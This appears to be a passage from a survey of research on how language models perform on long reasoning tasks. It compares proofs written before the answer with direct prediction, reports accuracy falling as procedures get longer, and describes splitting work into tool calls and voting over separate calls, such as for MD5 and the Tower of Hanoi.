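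### When written steps hurt

Reasoning text can also make a model worse on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in logic are true or false. One version wrote a formal proof before its answer, and the other answered directly. They trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

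The title refers to two shapes of task. A broad task, like a round loaf, has many different statements of any given size. A deep task, like a baguette, has fewer kinds of statement, but each statement takes many steps to settle.

| Statements | Shape | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement in propositional logic | Broad | Proof first |
| Only "if … then" | Broad | Proof first |
| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrow | Direct prediction |
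| Whether each pigeon can have its own hole | Deep and fairly narrow | Direct prediction |

On the pigeon problems, direct prediction was ahead by up to 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is an extreme case, because the shortest proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. The pattern held across three model families.

The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, but much of their drop in accuracy on deep problems came from proofs that never ended and so gave no answer. Direct prediction always gives an answer, and with only two possible answers it can be right without a proof. It would have less of an advantage on a task with many possible answers, such as adding two long numbers. Tong and colleagues checked the proofs and found that the proof before a correct answer wasn't always valid.

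They found a similar trade-off in a much simpler setting, with one-layer transformers trained from scratch. The task has B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model must say whether one symbol leads to another. The models train on pairs that are close together and are tested on pairs that are farther apart. As chains are added, accuracy falls in proportion to 1/B² when the model predicts the answer directly, but stays the same when it writes out the steps.

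On longer chains, direct prediction has the advantage instead. If H is the number of entries in the vectors inside the network, the longest chains the model can learn grow in proportion to H with direct prediction but only to √H with written steps. Doubling the chain length therefore requires vectors twice as long with direct prediction and four times as long with written steps. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the length of the written trace, which lists the symbols of a whole chain. The one symbol that decides the answer becomes hard to pick out from the others, as the needed bit does in a long parity problem.

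This result supports the finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a scratchpad doesn't reliably extend a model's range. The models here learned to imitate proofs produced by a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, so the result may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn to shorten a trace or stop.

### Long calculations without tools in 2026

The collapses of 2025 concern models that developers have since replaced, but accuracy still falls with length. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, published results for 15 open models in May. The prompt gives two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 operations, each of which uses earlier results. Here is one of their short procedures with the inputs 6 and 3:

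| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₃ = S₁ + S₂ | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 2 | S₄ = S₃ − S₂ | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| 3 | S₅ = S₄ / S₂ | 6 / 3 = 2 |
| 4 | S₆ = S₅ × S₃ | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| 5 | S₇ = S₆ − S₄ | 18 − 6 = 12 |

Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Repeated multiplication in some of the procedures can give results with more than 190 digits, and an answer had to match to three decimal places. But large numbers don't explain the whole decline, because accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

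Panda and colleagues found the first mistake in each attempt by the ten models that usually wrote out their steps. The models completed 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before the first mistake, but only 28.4% of a 95-step procedure. Most first mistakes were in arithmetic, but the share due to using the wrong earlier result, swapping two numbers or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures got longer. These mistakes resemble those of the small transformers, which could do each calculation but lost their place in the procedure.

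A model could also fail without making a mistake in any written step. On the longest procedures, 43.1% of incorrect responses contained no answer in the required form. Longer procedures also led models to write fewer steps than the prompt listed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often answered near the start of its response without writing any steps, and its accuracy dropped by more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.

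The average includes several small models and two that did badly at every length. Panda and colleagues didn't test commercial models, but length affects those too. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was less accurate on longer program runs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reports that frontier models got more than half of multiplications right with numbers of up to eight digits, but that every model failed at 15 digits. The models could manage addition of large numbers. Kreitner and colleagues had measured much higher accuracy for GPT-5 on numbers of up to 15 digits. The two tests may have differed in how long both numbers were and how much reasoning they allowed. Multiplication is a harder test of length than addition because the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the number of digits.

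*LongCoT*, also from April 2026, is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, chess and mathematics. Each question is short, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can do the individual steps, yet GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. These scores measure more than exact execution, because a model must also decide which steps to take and track how they depend on one another. Several newer models have been released since these results.

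### Tools and separate calls

Tools can do the arithmetic while the model keeps track of the state. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b this way by having it compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. A small change to any intermediate result produces a completely different code, so a model can't guess the code.

MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round, the model calls three tools, which look up constants and do the arithmetic. It then has to shift the numbers itself:

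new (a, b, c, d) = (d, result of the round, b, c).

With two calls at the start and two at the end, the calculation takes 2 + 64 × 3 + 2 = 196 calls. Among the runs with one provider, 34 produced a code, and 21 of those codes were right. Another 71 runs produced no code, although some were development runs that the researchers had cut short. The success rate is 62% for completed runs and 20% for all logged runs.

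The tools calculated correctly in every failed run. The most common new mistake was in the shift. Seven long runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, but none of the successful runs did.

The model usually failed unless its earlier reasoning stayed in its context. It also failed when the same text appeared in its ordinary messages instead of in the channel reserved for reasoning. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning. The results may differ because the models were trained on different kinds of context, since a model should do best when its context resembles what it was trained on.

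In another version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the most common result. The two copies could compute the whole code without relying on ordinary software for exact arithmetic. Most failures still came from the copy that kept track of the state.

Another approach is to split the procedure into short calls, so that the model doesn't have to work through one long text. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handles a single move. The software discards suspicious responses and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes.

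Such voting makes rare errors extremely rare. Suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, and that calls are independent. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 970,000, so a million moves would contain about one error on average. With a lead of four, it is about one in 96 million, and the chance of any error in the million moves is about 1%. However, voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

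*LEAD* (2026) also concludes that a model can carry out a long task reliably only by working on separate parts of it, even when the prompt gives the strategy. The Tower of Hanoi is easy to divide because the positions of the disks, like a state in an inductive scratchpad, contain all the information the next call needs.
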